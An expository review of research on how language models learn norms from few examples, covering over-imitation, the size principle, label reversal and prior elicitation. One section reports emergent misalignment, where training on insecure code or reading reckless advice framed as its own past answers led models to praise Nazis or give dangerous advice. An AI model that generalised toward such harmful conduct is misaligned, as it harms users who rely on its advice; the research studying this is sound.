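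Low rates of following the norm don't necessarily mean that a model failed to infer it. The model could have inferred that "drendal" has replaced "and" but still write "and" once in a long message. Telling the model the norm outright would show how many of the failures are slips like this.

Other results are harder to explain as slips. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit began messages with "gramblix" 62 percent of the time when that was the norm, but began them with "zorbax" less than 2 percent of the time when that was the norm. Anyone who had noticed that every message opens with the same strange word would do about equally well on both. Wynn and colleagues suggest that how a model splits words into pieces, the templates it has learned and the particular conversations it was given may matter as much as the complexity of the norm.

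At least one apparent failure may have come from an instruction in a prompt. With the same model, Contrastive followed a norm of including a star symbol 79 percent of the time and a norm of including a star emoji 0 percent of the time. The prompt for its editing step requires plain text with no special characters. About a third of the 48 norms require a symbol or an emoji, so the instruction could have stopped the module from following norms it had correctly inferred.

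Wynn and colleagues conclude that the gap in normative competence is not just a result of scale. Their results for isolated norms don't support this very well, because the average rate roughly doubled with the largest model, Gemma 4 31B, which is still small by the standards of late 2026. Their tests of what else the newcomer copied provide better evidence.

### Copying members' habits

In these tests, individual members had habits that nobody enforced. For example, the norm might be to include a lightning bolt, while one member also liked to add a star. Wynn and colleagues measured over-imitation, which they define as the share of interactions in which the newcomer copied any of these habits.

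The better a module and its model followed the norm, the more they over-imitated. Many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which take account of sanctions, still over-imitated, but somewhat less.

The measure exaggerates the problem a little. In one case, members had one norm and three habits. A newcomer that copied each of these four features independently 40 percent of the time would follow the norm in 40 percent of its messages and copy at least one habit in 78 percent. It would appear to prefer the habits even though it treated all four features alike. Still, a newcomer that treats them alike has failed to tell which one the group enforces.

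A model that adds a star in Direct Edit is also following its instructions, which are to match the patterns in past conversations, and a member's star is one of those patterns. The input to Infer + Edit contains no refusals, so the model has no sanctions to learn from. Neither module therefore provides much evidence about whether a model can recognize enforcement.

The other modules' descriptions are more revealing. In the lightning-bolt case, the Theory of Mind module's description required every message to contain the lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". In another case, the norm was to include a star, and one habit was to write "velmish". The Contrastive module's description required "velmish" and did not mention the star.

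### What a Bayesian learner would conclude

An ideal learner would have done better with the same conversations. Suppose one member puts a star in every message, another never does, and the two keep answering each other. If the community enforced stars, the first member would have refused to answer the second. A learner who knows that members always enforce the norm therefore needs only one such exchange to assign a likelihood of zero to any rule that requires stars.

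The learner would find it harder to explain the stars as a habit if both members used them. Suppose the learner thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the community requires stars and a 2 percent chance that any given member uses them out of habit. The chance that both members happen to have the habit is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 percent. After seeing stars in all their messages, the learner should be about 96 percent sure that the community requires them.

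*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) recommends a similar test, in which agents identify norms by looking for collective behavior that individual desires don't explain. One member's star would fail this test because it isn't collective. Tan and Ong's model of littering and cafeteria trays also separates norms from personal desires.

A learner that did not know people have habits would mistake those habits for rules. Such a learner might see only messages containing the lightning bolt, the star, "side" and "velmish", each of which would appear in one message in ten if it were optional. The size principle favors the rule that requires all four, because that rule covers the fewest messages. Each message multiplies the odds of that rule over the rule that requires only the lightning bolt by 1,000. Over-imitation can therefore come from sound inference over too narrow a set of hypotheses, as well as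 from copying. The forum's newcomer would face the same difficulty if all three removed posts contained links.

The sanctions carry little information. A newcomer who gets "No response" can tell that something was wrong, but not what. Even with a list of all 48 norms, the newcomer would need at least five or six well-chosen messages to find the right one from replies and refusals alone. It had no such list, so it had to learn mostly from what the members wrote.

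But the members' messages have much in common besides the norm. Both members run on the same model and may write similarly. In one case, Infer + Edit inferred that members had to reason in a clear, structured and precise way and include the phrase "As an AI language model", although only the phrase was required. If every accepted message was also clear and structured, observation alone could not have ruled out the other requirements.

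A newcomer can settle such questions by leaving something out and seeing whether the members still reply. Wynn and colleagues set in advance how the chance of taking part would rise, and left the design of modules that choose when to watch and when to take part to future work. They also tried having the Theory of Mind module output a confidence level for each guess. On six norms with Qwen3 8B, this raised the rate of norm-following only from 20.0 to 20.9 percent, with large differences between norms.

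### When copying everything makes sense

Even a learner who suspects that a habit is optional may be right to copy it. Let p be the probability that the community requires a feature, B the value of the members' answers and c the cost of adding the feature. Copying is worthwhile when

p × B > c

If the answers are worth 100 points and adding a star takes away 0.1 points, the newcomer should add a star whenever there is more than a 0.1 percent chance that it is compulsory. Copying a habit with such a small penalty therefore doesn't show that a model mistakes it for a norm. Similarly, tourists in a foreign temple often take off their hats because everyone else has.

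Wynn and colleagues addressed this by giving members habits that would take up much of a newcomer's message, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or laying out their reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps. They limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and told both the newcomer and the module about the limit. A sonnet has fourteen lines of about eight words each, so it would use up more than half the limit. If the newcomer lost 50 of the 100 points as a result, it should copy the sonnet only if it thought that the community more likely than not required one.

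Under these conditions, accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply for nearly every combination of module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, both fell by more than 50 percent in every module. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying the habits and ran out of room for the norm and the answer.

This is their best evidence that the copying was not a precaution. As their explanation predicts, the combinations that over-imitated most when habits took little effort also had the largest fall in norm-following when habits took a lot of effort. But the habits that take more effort also make the members' messages longer and busier, which could explain some of the fall. For example, a lightning bolt is harder to notice below a sonnet. A version in which members wrote equally long messages without a conspicuous habit would separate the two effects.

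Children seem to be more selective than models. They often copy actions that serve no purpose, such as tapping a box before opening it, and psychologists have argued that they do so because they take the action to be a norm. As Wynn and colleagues report, Stefanie Keupp and colleagues found in 2016 that preschoolers copied fewer unnecessary actions when copying had a downside. On this view, models also over-imitate, but they do so regardless of the downside.

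The comparison is not quite fair to the models. A child can often see that tapping a box does nothing to open it. The newcomer has no such clue, because the real norms in its community are as pointless as the habits, and a sonnet serves no more purpose than "gramblix". Giving adults the same conversations and word limit would show how much of the difference is due to the task.

Moral norms are usually easier to guess from their content. If a workplace punishes people for taking their colleagues' lunches, and one senior employee also never uses the elevator, a model hardly needs to see any sanctions to guess which is the norm. The experiment may therefore underestimate how well models would handle moral norms. But a correct verdict on a moral norm is also weak evidence of normative competence, because a model could have reached it from its training alone. Pairs of cases that share their wording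 but differ in moral content can help show what a verdict depends on. An experimenter could test normative competence itself by giving the workplace an unexpected norm, so that it ignores the missing lunches and scolds everyone who takes the elevator.

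## How widely models extend a norm after a few examples

An employee who sees three colleagues scolded for taking the elevator still has to work out whether the norm covers that one elevator, every elevator in the building, or anything that saves the staff effort. People tend to generalize more narrowly as they see more similar examples, and researchers disagree about whether language models do too. In some experiments, models hardly generalized beyond the examples, while in others, a few examples on one subject changed a model's answers on unrelated subjects. The experiments on narrowing used numbers, cities and animals, so they are only indirect evidence about norms.

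### The human yardstick

In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed that the chance of extending a response from one thing to another falls exponentially as the two become less alike. He expected this to hold for any intelligent agent. Peterson and Griffiths consider the size principle a good candidate for a second universal law. If they are right, language models should follow it too.

Their evidence comes from people and is uneven, which suggests a widespread tendency more than a law. Besides the nouns and photographs described earlier, they analyzed 17 sets of similarity ratings from other studies. The size principle predicts that a feature shared by 10 things should count four times as much toward similarity as one shared by 40. The correlation between a feature's size and its weight averaged −0.63 across these sets, but very few of the individual correlations were reliable, because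 only a handful of features in each set had any weight. Two nearly identical sets about fruit gave correlations of −0.24 and −0.53.

A similarity rating also compares only two things, so it can't show whether people narrow a concept as they see more examples. Researchers can test this with the number game, which they have now given to several language models.

### The number game with o1-mini

In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) tested o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They used the 255 sets of one to four example numbers from *A Large Dataset of Generalization Patterns in the Number Game*, for which human answers already existed. For each set, they asked the model whether each number from 1 to 100 belonged to the same concept and encouraged it to answer yes or no. They repeated the procedure ten times.

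They compared both sets of answers with a Bayesian model much like Tenenbaum's. It divides its prior equally between mathematical rules, such as "multiples of five", and intervals, such as "20 to 30". They measured disagreement with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical patterns of answers and 1 for completely different ones. The average divergence from the Bayesian model was 0.36 for people and 0.56 for o1-mini.

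The difference was largest when there was only one example. Given only the number 15, people and the Bayesian model extended the concept partly to nearby numbers and partly to other multiples of five, while o1-mini accepted 15 and almost nothing else. Given 70 and 15, o1-mini found a rule that fitted both, as people did. Given 10 and 3, people became gradually less likely to accept numbers farther from the examples, but o1-mini did not show this pattern. With four examples, o1-mini was about as close to the Bayesian model as people were.

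o1-mini therefore began with a very narrow concept and widened it as examples arrived. A model that treated the forum's removal page this way would conclude from the first post that moderators object to that photo editor, and would reach "no software advertisements" only after seeing the others.

But the yes-or-no format may exaggerate this difference. Suppose that after seeing 15, a group of people and a model both think there is a 30 percent chance that 20 belongs. If people vary in their guesses, about 30 percent of them might say yes. A model that always gives its best guess would say no all ten times and appear not to generalize, even though its estimate was the same. The format can't explain why GPT-4's judgments differed from people's, though, because Ellis used the probabilities behind GPT-4's answers.

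### Taking the Bayesian model apart

To find out where o1-mini and people differed, Bazigaran and Sohn fitted the Bayesian model to each and then removed parts of it. They first varied the share of the prior given to rules. The best-fitting share was 90 percent for people and 100 percent for o1-mini, which suggests that o1-mini made little use of intervals.

They then built three reduced models. The first dropped the size principle, so every hypothesis that fitted the examples had the same likelihood. The second used only the most probable hypothesis instead of averaging over all of them. The third also used a single hypothesis, but left out the prior and used whichever one made the examples most likely. The table shows how far each model's predictions diverged from the answers, so lower numbers mean a better fit.

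| Bayesian model | People | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Baseline adjusted to fit | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| No size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Single most probable hypothesis | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| No prior, single most likely hypothesis | 0.66 | 0.42 |

For people, averaging over hypotheses mattered a great deal, but the size principle barely mattered. The model without it fitted people slightly worse than the adjusted model and slightly better than the baseline. This weakens the case for using the size principle as the human standard. In Tenenbaum's original study, removing it lowered the fit considerably, but that study had only eight participants. Averaging over all 255 sets could also hide an effect that appears mainly in the larger sets, since the size principle makes little difference with one or two examples.

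The Bayesian account of people is incomplete, since a divergence of 0.30 remains even after adjustment. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) describes an attempt to find what the account misses by training a neural network on human answers to the same 255 sets.

For o1-mini the pattern was reversed. Removing the size principle gave the worst fit, and removing the prior gave the best. A single example shows why. The Bayesian model's intervals include single numbers, so one of its hypotheses is "only 15". That hypothesis gives the example 15 a likelihood of 1, while "multiples of five", which covers 20 numbers, gives it 1/20. Without a prior that makes "only 15" implausible, it becomes the most probable hypothesis. Likewise, without such a prior, the most probable rule on the forum would be the one that forbids only the three removed posts.

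o1-mini's answers thus resemble those of a learner who applies the size principle with nothing to restrain it. They also resemble those of a program that rejects any number it hasn't been shown, at least until there are enough examples to suggest a pattern. Bazigaran and Sohn suggest that o1-mini may not consider several hypotheses at once. But their best model for it still had a divergence of 0.42, so none of the models describes it well. Their two findings also sit uneasily together. The first says that o1-mini ignores intervals, while the success of the model without a prior seems to depend on intervals that contain a single number.

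Other models did worse. DeepSeek-V3 mostly failed to go beyond the examples. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, sometimes accepted nearly every number and sometimes accepted none. All these models are old now, and there don't appear to be comparable results for the leading models of 2026. Those may well do better, especially if they can reason first. Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning made some models' posteriors nearly exact.

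### Candidate rules that models don't use

A model may answer differently from people because it can't generate the right rules, or because it doesn't weigh them when it answers. Ellis's work offers some evidence for the second explanation. He prompted Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, to propose rules in English for each set of example numbers. His program translated each rule into code to determine which numbers it covered, then weighed the rules using a prior and the size principle. With a prior tuned to human answers, the program closely matched people's ratings after 50 to 100 proposals, whereas Tenenbaum's model had used thousands of hypotheses.

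Ellis got a similar result when people learned concepts about colored shapes, such as "the largest blue one". His program explained 81 percent of the variation in people's answers, much more than GPT-4 did on its own. The language models of 2023 could therefore supply many of the candidate concepts that people seem to consider, even though GPT-4's own answers didn't reflect them. Part of the close fit comes from tuning the prior, which he found was critical for the shapes.

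Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) tested the size principle more directly in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*. They gave five models, including GPT-4o, sets of numbers or cities that fitted at least two rules. For example, 93, 43, 83 and 53 are all odd and all end in 3. Of the numbers up to 100, fifty are odd and ten end in 3, so four examples favor the narrower rule by a factor of 5^4, or 625. Similarly, someone who sees Austin, Dallas and Houston should think of Texan cities before American ones.

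Padmanabhan and colleagues measured how well each model's verdicts matched the narrowest rule that fitted, and whether the match improved with more examples. When they only asked for a verdict, they found no strong evidence of improvement. They considered whether the models knew too little about the numbers and cities, but a model's knowledge did not predict how sensitive it was to the number of examples. The match did improve when they showed the models worked examples of reasoning from a rule to a verdict, or listed the properties of every number in the prompt. With the properties listed, GPT-4o's answers about numbers aligned almost perfectly with people's. This comparison avoids the difficulty with yes-or-no answers in Bazigaran and Sohn's study, because Padmanabhan and colleagues used the majority answer for people too.

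But it isn't clear that listing the properties made GPT-4o use the size principle. The prompt listed properties of both examples and of the new number, stating for 64 that it is even, a perfect square and divisible by 4 and 8. A model could answer by checking whether the new number had every property the examples shared. When one rule is nested inside another, this gives the same answers as choosing the narrower rule, but it requires no judgment about how the examples were chosen. The researchers would have had to change the story about where the examples came from to tell the two methods apart.

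A model might interpret the removal page more as people do if the prompt first asks it to list the rules the moderators could be following. But its list might not contain the rules people have in mind, since people's expectations about rules come partly from being scolded.

### Animals, birds and vehicles

In property induction, a psychologist tells people that some categories have an unfamiliar property and asks whether others have it too. For example, people might be told that robins have sesamoid bones and asked whether sparrows do. In both this task and norm learning, the learner has to decide how far to generalize from a few examples, which can be more or less varied.

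*Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (Han, Ransom and colleagues, 2023) compared people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven known patterns in inductive judgments. In the first experiment, 120 people judged which argument was stronger in pairs drawn from a pool of 792 about mammals, birds and vehicles. GPT-4 reproduced nearly all of the patterns, while GPT-3.5 missed many of them.

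In one of these patterns, called premise diversity, people generalize more widely from examples that differ more. They think a property is more likely to extend to rabbits if lions and giraffes share it than if lions and tigers do, since a property shared by lions and tigers might be specific to big cats. On the forum, removing advertisements for software, shoes and sofas should suggest a wider ban than removing three for software. GPT-4 mostly matched people on patterns of this kind. But it didn't necessarily reason about sampling, because a model based only on similarity predicts the same pattern. In that model, lions and giraffes support a wider conclusion because together they resemble more of the other mammals.

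GPT-4's one notable failure was on non-monotonicity, in which an additional example makes a conclusion weaker. People who hear that flies have a property are fairly willing to extend it to bees. They become less willing if they then hear that orangutans have it too, since the property no longer looks specific to insects. The forum calculation has the same feature, because each further software advertisement lowers the probability that the shoe advertisement is forbidden. Han and colleagues note that in people this effect depends on assumptions about how the examples were chosen, so GPT-4 failed on a pattern that requires a learner to consider why someone mentioned orangutans.

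### A test with norms

Researchers appear not to have published an experiment in which they give language models sample violations like those in Nichols's studies and then ask whether the rule also forbids allowing the outcome. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. An unfamiliar rule would be best, because models couldn't recall the answer. Suppose a nature reserve has a rule about its blue gates, and every sample violation describes a visitor who opened a gate and left it open. Researchers could then ask whether a visitor who walks past an open gate also breaks the rule.

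The experimenter would vary the number of violations and the story about how they were selected. In one version, a ranger picks them at random from a complete list of violations, while in the other, the ranger picks visits at random and each one turns out to be a violation. Say there are 10 ways to leave a gate open and 30 ways to walk past an open one, as with the litter in the park. The table gives the probability that each of four kinds of learner assigns to walking past being forbidden.

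| Learner | List of violations: after 1 | After 3 | Random visits: after 1 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size principle, attends to the story | 0.20 | 0.015 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Size principle, ignores the story | 0.20 | 0.015 | 0.20 | 0.015 |
| Expects 80% of rules to be act-based, no size principle | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Forbids only what it has seen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As in the park case, a single violation can't distinguish the first three learners, so the experiment needs both the extra examples and the second story. It also needs probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers, which would turn most of the numbers in the table into "no".

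Real models will probably fall somewhere between these learners. The experimenter could describe each one with two numbers, fitted separately for each story:

log odds of the act-based rule = b + s × n × log(40/10)

Here n is the number of violations, b represents the prior, and s is 1 for a learner who follows the size principle fully and 0 for one who ignores it. For example, if a model's probability that walking past is forbidden falls from 0.30 after one violation to 0.15 after three, s is about 0.32 and the implied prior for the act-based rule is about 0.6. The adults in the island study treated four violations as roughly one piece of evidence, which would correspond to an s of about 0.25. A model with a similar value would be narrowing the norm about as people do, though its s would be far below the ideal of 1.

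### Narrow examples with broad effects

Models can also generalize far too widely. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) recounts the best-known case. Betley and colleagues trained a model further on programming answers that contained security flaws, and it began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

That effect came from changing the model's weights. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports a consistent relationship between how often a trained-in character appears in the training domain and how often it appears elsewhere, which is evidence that the effect follows some regular pattern. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) cautions that the effect is brittle. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to reverse the damage quickly, but the researchers found that response length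 largely explained the apparent reversal.

Afonin and colleagues reported a similar effect from examples in a prompt alone, in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, then tested what about the prompt produces it. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice, all about money or all about extreme sports. The same text appeared either as the assistant's own earlier answers or as documents to consult. They then asked 64 questions, most of them on other topics, and had another model judge whether each answer was misaligned. People who didn't know which condition an answer came from checked a sample of these judgments.

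Presenting the reckless advice as the model's own earlier answers, rather than as documents, raised the rate of misaligned answers by 30.0 percentage points for advice about money and 31.6 points for advice about sports. The documents produced almost no misaligned answers. When Liu and colleagues kept only the 35 questions furthest from money and physical risk, the rates were 28.6 and 31.4 percent with earlier answers and just over 1 percent with documents. One user asked about feeling isolated after moving abroad. Gemini recommended cutting off their existing social support when it had read the advice as its own earlier answers, but suggested learning the language gradually and finding a community when it had read the advice as documents.

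Grok 4.1 showed a smaller effect, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. Liu and colleagues didn't give people the same material, so the study doesn't show whether Gemini generalized more widely than a person would if asked to continue in the same manner.

The examples showed conduct without labeling it right or wrong, and when the researchers presented the same exchanges as negative examples, the effect disappeared. A removal page with every entry marked "not allowed" would therefore be unlikely to cause the effect, but a prompt containing a moderator's past decisions might. If eight of those decisions were needlessly harsh toward advertisers, a susceptible model asked to continue the moderator's work could become harsh toward jokes and questions as well.

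### A prior over kinds of speaker

A Bayesian learner could generalize this widely if its hypotheses were about speakers instead of rules. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that language models learn to simulate many characters from their training text, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They suggest that training a model on an answer makes it more like the sort of character who would give that answer. A person who deliberately inserts security flaws into code is more likely than most to be malicious in other ways, so training a model on such code could make it more malicious in general.

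Their argument is mainly about training, but the same inference can run within a prompt. Suppose a model starts with three hypotheses about who is speaking:

- The speaker is careful, with a prior of 0.98, and gives reckless advice about money 5 percent of the time.
- The speaker is reckless about money only, with a prior of 0.002, and gives such advice 90 percent of the time.
- The speaker is reckless about everything, with a prior of 0.018, and also gives such advice 90 percent of the time.

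In this illustration, the probability that the speaker is reckless about everything is 0.24 after one piece of reckless financial advice and 0.89 after three. The examples quickly rule out a careful speaker, but they can't distinguish someone who is reckless only about money from someone who is reckless about everything, because both would give the same financial advice. To distinguish them, the learner relies on its prior, which includes an overhypothesis that character is consistent, so that people who are reckless about money are usually reckless in general.

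The size principle doesn't help here because the questions determined the topic. If someone asks three questions about money, every speaker has to talk about money. But suppose the three answers were drawn at random from everything reckless the speaker had ever said, across ten topics. For a generally reckless speaker, all three would be about money only once in 1,000 draws, and the odds would change from nine to one in favor of general recklessness to 111 to one against it.

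The speaker account explains why the documents had so little effect. Reckless advice in a document is evidence about whoever wrote it, but little evidence about the assistant. Marks and colleagues explain a similar finding from training the same way. Training on insecure code no longer makes a model broadly misaligned if the user's request explicitly asks for such code, because writing what somebody asked for isn't a sign of malice.

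Other results fit less well. Liu and colleagues put the reckless advice into the output of a software tool and told the models to continue in the same style and attitude. Grok mostly ignored this instruction but followed it when the advice appeared as the assistant's own, which makes sense if Grok distinguishes between speakers. Gemini followed the advice about equally in both cases, which looks more like following the instruction. Liu and colleagues accept that ordinary instruction-following could explain much of what they found.

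The number of examples is a problem too. More reckless answers should make a reckless speaker more probable, yet Gemini's effect for money was strongest with two to eight examples and faded in longer prompts as it refused more often. Bigelow and colleagues found the steadier pattern that the speaker account predicts when they gave Llama up to 128 answers from someone with a given trait. In their equation, with no steering, the trait becomes more likely than not after

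N* = (−b / c)^(1/k)

examples, where b is the starting log odds, c is the strength of the evidence and k is the exponent on the number of examples. The smaller k is, the less each further example adds. With c = 1 and k = 0.5, lowering the starting log odds from −4 to −8 raises the number needed from 16 to 64. The predicted crossover points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97. But their test questions were about the same trait as the examples, so they measured how fast a character takes hold and not how far it spreads.

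A direct test of the speaker account would vary only the prompt's description of how the examples were selected. Gemini would get the same eight answers about money, presented as its own, with a note that they were either its answers to everything the user had asked or a random sample of its worst answers on all subjects. If Gemini is inferring a character and takes account of sampling, it should be reckless only about money after the second note. If it is just continuing the text, the choice of note should make little difference.

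## When prior knowledge and safety training resist a taught norm

If an office let anyone take a colleague's lunch from the fridge, a new employee would need some convincing that this was the norm, because nearly everywhere else it counts as theft. So would a language model that has read about many other offices. Bayes' rule shows how much evidence should be enough, so it can help distinguish reasonable doubt from a failure to learn.

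With two hypotheses, the calculation is simplest in odds:

odds after n cases = starting odds × (likelihood ratio)^n

The likelihood ratio is the probability of each case under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Suppose the employee starts with odds of 100 to 1 against the office allowing people to take one another's lunches. She then sees people do it, and nobody objects. If the office allows it, nobody would ever object. If the office forbids it, suppose people would let a quarter of the thefts pass. Each lunch taken without objection then favors "allowed" by a factor of 1/0.25, or 4.

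| Unchallenged lunches | Odds | Probability that the office allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 to 1 against | 0.01 |
| 1 | 25 to 1 against | 0.04 |
| 2 | 6.3 to 1 against | 0.14 |
| 3 | 1.6 to 1 against | 0.39 |
| 4 | 2.6 to 1 in favor | 0.72 |
| 5 | 10 to 1 in favor | 0.91 |
| 6 | 41 to 1 in favor | 0.98 |

The employee should change her mind at the fourth lunch, since the break-even point is log(100) / log(4), or about 3.3 lunches. Each lunch multiplies the odds, so overcoming a much stronger prior takes relatively few more. At odds of a million to one against, ten lunches would be enough.

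These figures assume that every example counts in full. In Bigelow and colleagues' persona experiments, each further example added less than the one before. A learner who discounted examples this way, with an exponent of 0.5, would need 12 lunches to overcome odds of 100 to 1 and 100 lunches to overcome odds of a million to 1.

A model that still answers "not allowed" after four example lunches may have started with a lower probability that the office allows the behavior, or it may be learning less from each example. It may also have inferred that the office allows the behavior but still answer that it is wrong. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to vary the number of examples and ask separately whether the office allows the behavior and whether it is wrong.

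### Norms that models already know

Most everyday norms can't show whether a model learns from examples, because the model would give the right verdict without them. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models already predict such norms. They combined 37 behaviors with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or singing in an elevator. A sample of 555 Americans had rated how appropriate these were from 0 to 9, with about 40 people rating each scenario. The researchers had the models predict the average ratings without showing them any ratings.

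| Model | Average error in points | Participants it beat | Participants it beat with predictions rounded to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The comparison favors the models because participants gave their own ratings, while the models predicted the average. Someone who sees nothing wrong with kissing at the movies might rate it 9 while knowing that most people wouldn't. Strimling and colleagues argue that such ratings are mostly estimates of a shared standard, but they accept that a fairer test would give people the same prediction task. Still, the models predicted the average ratings well, with GPT-5's predictions explaining 91 percent of the variation.

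When a norm is this familiar, a model can give the correct verdict without learning from the examples, so learning should be measured by how far its answer moves from the one it gives with no examples. Arbitrary norms, like the invented greetings in Wynn and colleagues' debates, avoid this problem, but they can't be used to test whether a model will give up something it believes.

The models' mistakes are more useful here because they are cases where the norm is real and the model's prior is demonstrably wrong. People thought reading in class was fine, with an average rating of 7.9, but Claude Sonnet 4 guessed 5.7 points too low and Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9. An experimenter could show a model a few classroom cases with people's real verdicts and see how many it needs to correct its estimate.

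### Reversing the labels

Researchers have more often created a conflict by swapping the labels on familiar material. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues gave models 16 examples of each class for tasks such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. They reversed a growing share of the labels in the prompt but scored the models' answers against the true labels. Accuracy would stay high if a model ignored the reversed labels and fall below 50 percent if it followed them.

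When every label was reversed, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, dropped from 90.3 to 22.5 percent. Small models barely changed their answers, which is hard to explain by a strong prior alone. If each example multiplied the odds that the labels were reversed by four, 32 examples would overcome prior odds of more than 10^19 to 1 against it. The small models must have made little use of the labels, discounted repeated examples heavily, or lacked a hypothesis in which the labels were reversed.

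Those models are now outdated, and newer tests on small open models gave different results. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model he reports in most detail, accuracy on one set of film reviews was 92.5 percent after eight correctly labeled examples and 47.4 percent after eight with reversed labels. He concludes that a few examples can't make models of this size redefine a label.

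But the eight reversed examples did have a large effect. With no examples, the model agreed with the true labels about 90 percent of the time, so a drop to 47.4 percent means that roughly half its answers switched. One reversed example had lowered agreement by only 5 to 10 points on such tasks. A model that splits about evenly after eight examples might well favor the reversed labels after sixteen, which is more than Krishna Kumar tried.

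*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model it tested, including some with little more than a billion parameters, could learn reversed tasks, such as one that swapped "hate" and "non-hate". The disagreement may be partly about what counts as learning. That paper looks at whether performance on the reversed task improves with more examples. By that standard, Llama also improved, since its agreement with the reversed labels rose from about 10 to 53 percent.

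No one appears to have published tests of this kind on the leading models of 2025 or 2026. These models may do the task easily, especially if they can first write out that the labels are swapped.

A model can also follow swapped labels without accepting an unusual norm. A child playing "opposite day" can call a kind act bad without changing her mind about kindness. If a prompt reversed every verdict on a list of acts, a model could treat "allowed" as a code for "not allowed". A better test would reverse only one verdict. For example, an office might let people take each other's lunches but still object to shouting and unpaid debts, so a model couldn't get all the answers right by swapping the labels.

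### Examples with only one verdict

A model can also seem to accept a new norm when it is only repeating a label. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six small base models eight examples that were all labeled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The models answered correctly at most 12 percent of the time, compared with 51 to 86 percent when the examples were split evenly between "cat" and "dog". Qwen3-8B was right 42 percent of the time when one of the eight labels was "dog", but never when all eight were "cat".

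Liu argues that models treat the labels in the prompt as the only possible answers. When the examples had nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", models gave those labels 42 to 67 percent of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2 percent. He considers this inconsistent with the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues. But a Bayesian learner who had seen eight nonsense answers in a row would expect another. The sudden drop at eight "cat" labels isn't irrational either, because a single "dog" label refutes the hypothesis that the answer is always "cat".

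The models retained their knowledge of dogs. Liu decoded the activity in the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B and found the correct answer almost every time, whichever labels the prompt used. Later layers replaced that answer. A model can therefore keep what it learned in training while its output follows the prompt.

Every entry on the forum's removal page is marked "not allowed". After seeing three of them, a small model might say "not allowed" about the shoe advertisement without having inferred anything about advertisements, and this copying could look like the model overcoming its prior. To tell the two apart, the experimenter should also ask about the gardening question, which no plausible rule forbids, or add examples of posts that stayed up. Label copying can't be ruled out in larger models either until someone tests them.

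### Reading out a prior

Researchers have to know a model's prior to predict how many examples it should need. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted a method that psychologists use with people. They told GPT-4 a man's age and asked how long he would live. They then picked a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, asked again, and repeated this 12 times in each of 100 chains. If the model reasons in a Bayesian way, its predictions gradually stop depending on the starting age and come to reflect its prior.

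The forum example shows why this works. Suppose a learner sees one removed post and names the rule behind it, choosing each rule as often as its posterior probability warrants. The experimenter picks a random post that this rule forbids and shows only that post in the next round. After naming the software rule, the learner always sees a software advertisement next, and names the software rule again with a probability of 0.63. After naming the advertising rule, it sees a software advertisement only a quarter of the time, so it switches with a probability of 0.25 × 0.63, or 0.16. The long-run share p of rounds in which it names the software rule must satisfy

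p = 0.63 × p + 0.16 × (1 − p)

which gives 0.3, exactly the prior it started with. The experimenter never had to ask about the prior.

Zhu and Griffiths used the method on cause and effect, coin flips and everyday quantities such as cake baking times. The resulting priors broadly resembled those psychologists had found in people, though for causes and coins they compared the two only by eye. In the causal tasks, they also tested whether the priors helped predict GPT-4's other judgments. The predictions correlated with those judgments at 0.86 for causes that produce an effect and 0.79 for causes that prevent one, modestly better than the 0.85 and 0.72 from a flat prior.

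The method also fails if the model always gives its single best guess. In the forum example, the model would name the software rule as soon as it saw a software advertisement. It would then see only software advertisements and never name the other rule again. Every chain would settle on the software rule, and the experimenter would conclude that the rule had a prior of 1 when its actual prior was 0.3.

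Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, call such a result a "false prior". They recommend starting the chains from different values, since a true prior shouldn't depend on where the chains start. On coin flips, three of the six models they tested passed this check, but GPT-4o-mini failed. All six passed on life expectancy. Passing doesn't prove that the result is a true prior, however. GPT-4o's coin chains always ended at 100 percent heads, which Cui and Yu attribute to the procedure rather than to a belief about coins. The best-guess learner on the forum would also pass, because all its chains end in the same place.

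*AutoElicit* describes another check, which tests whether the prior inferred from a model's in-context predictions matches the prior the model gives when prompted for it.

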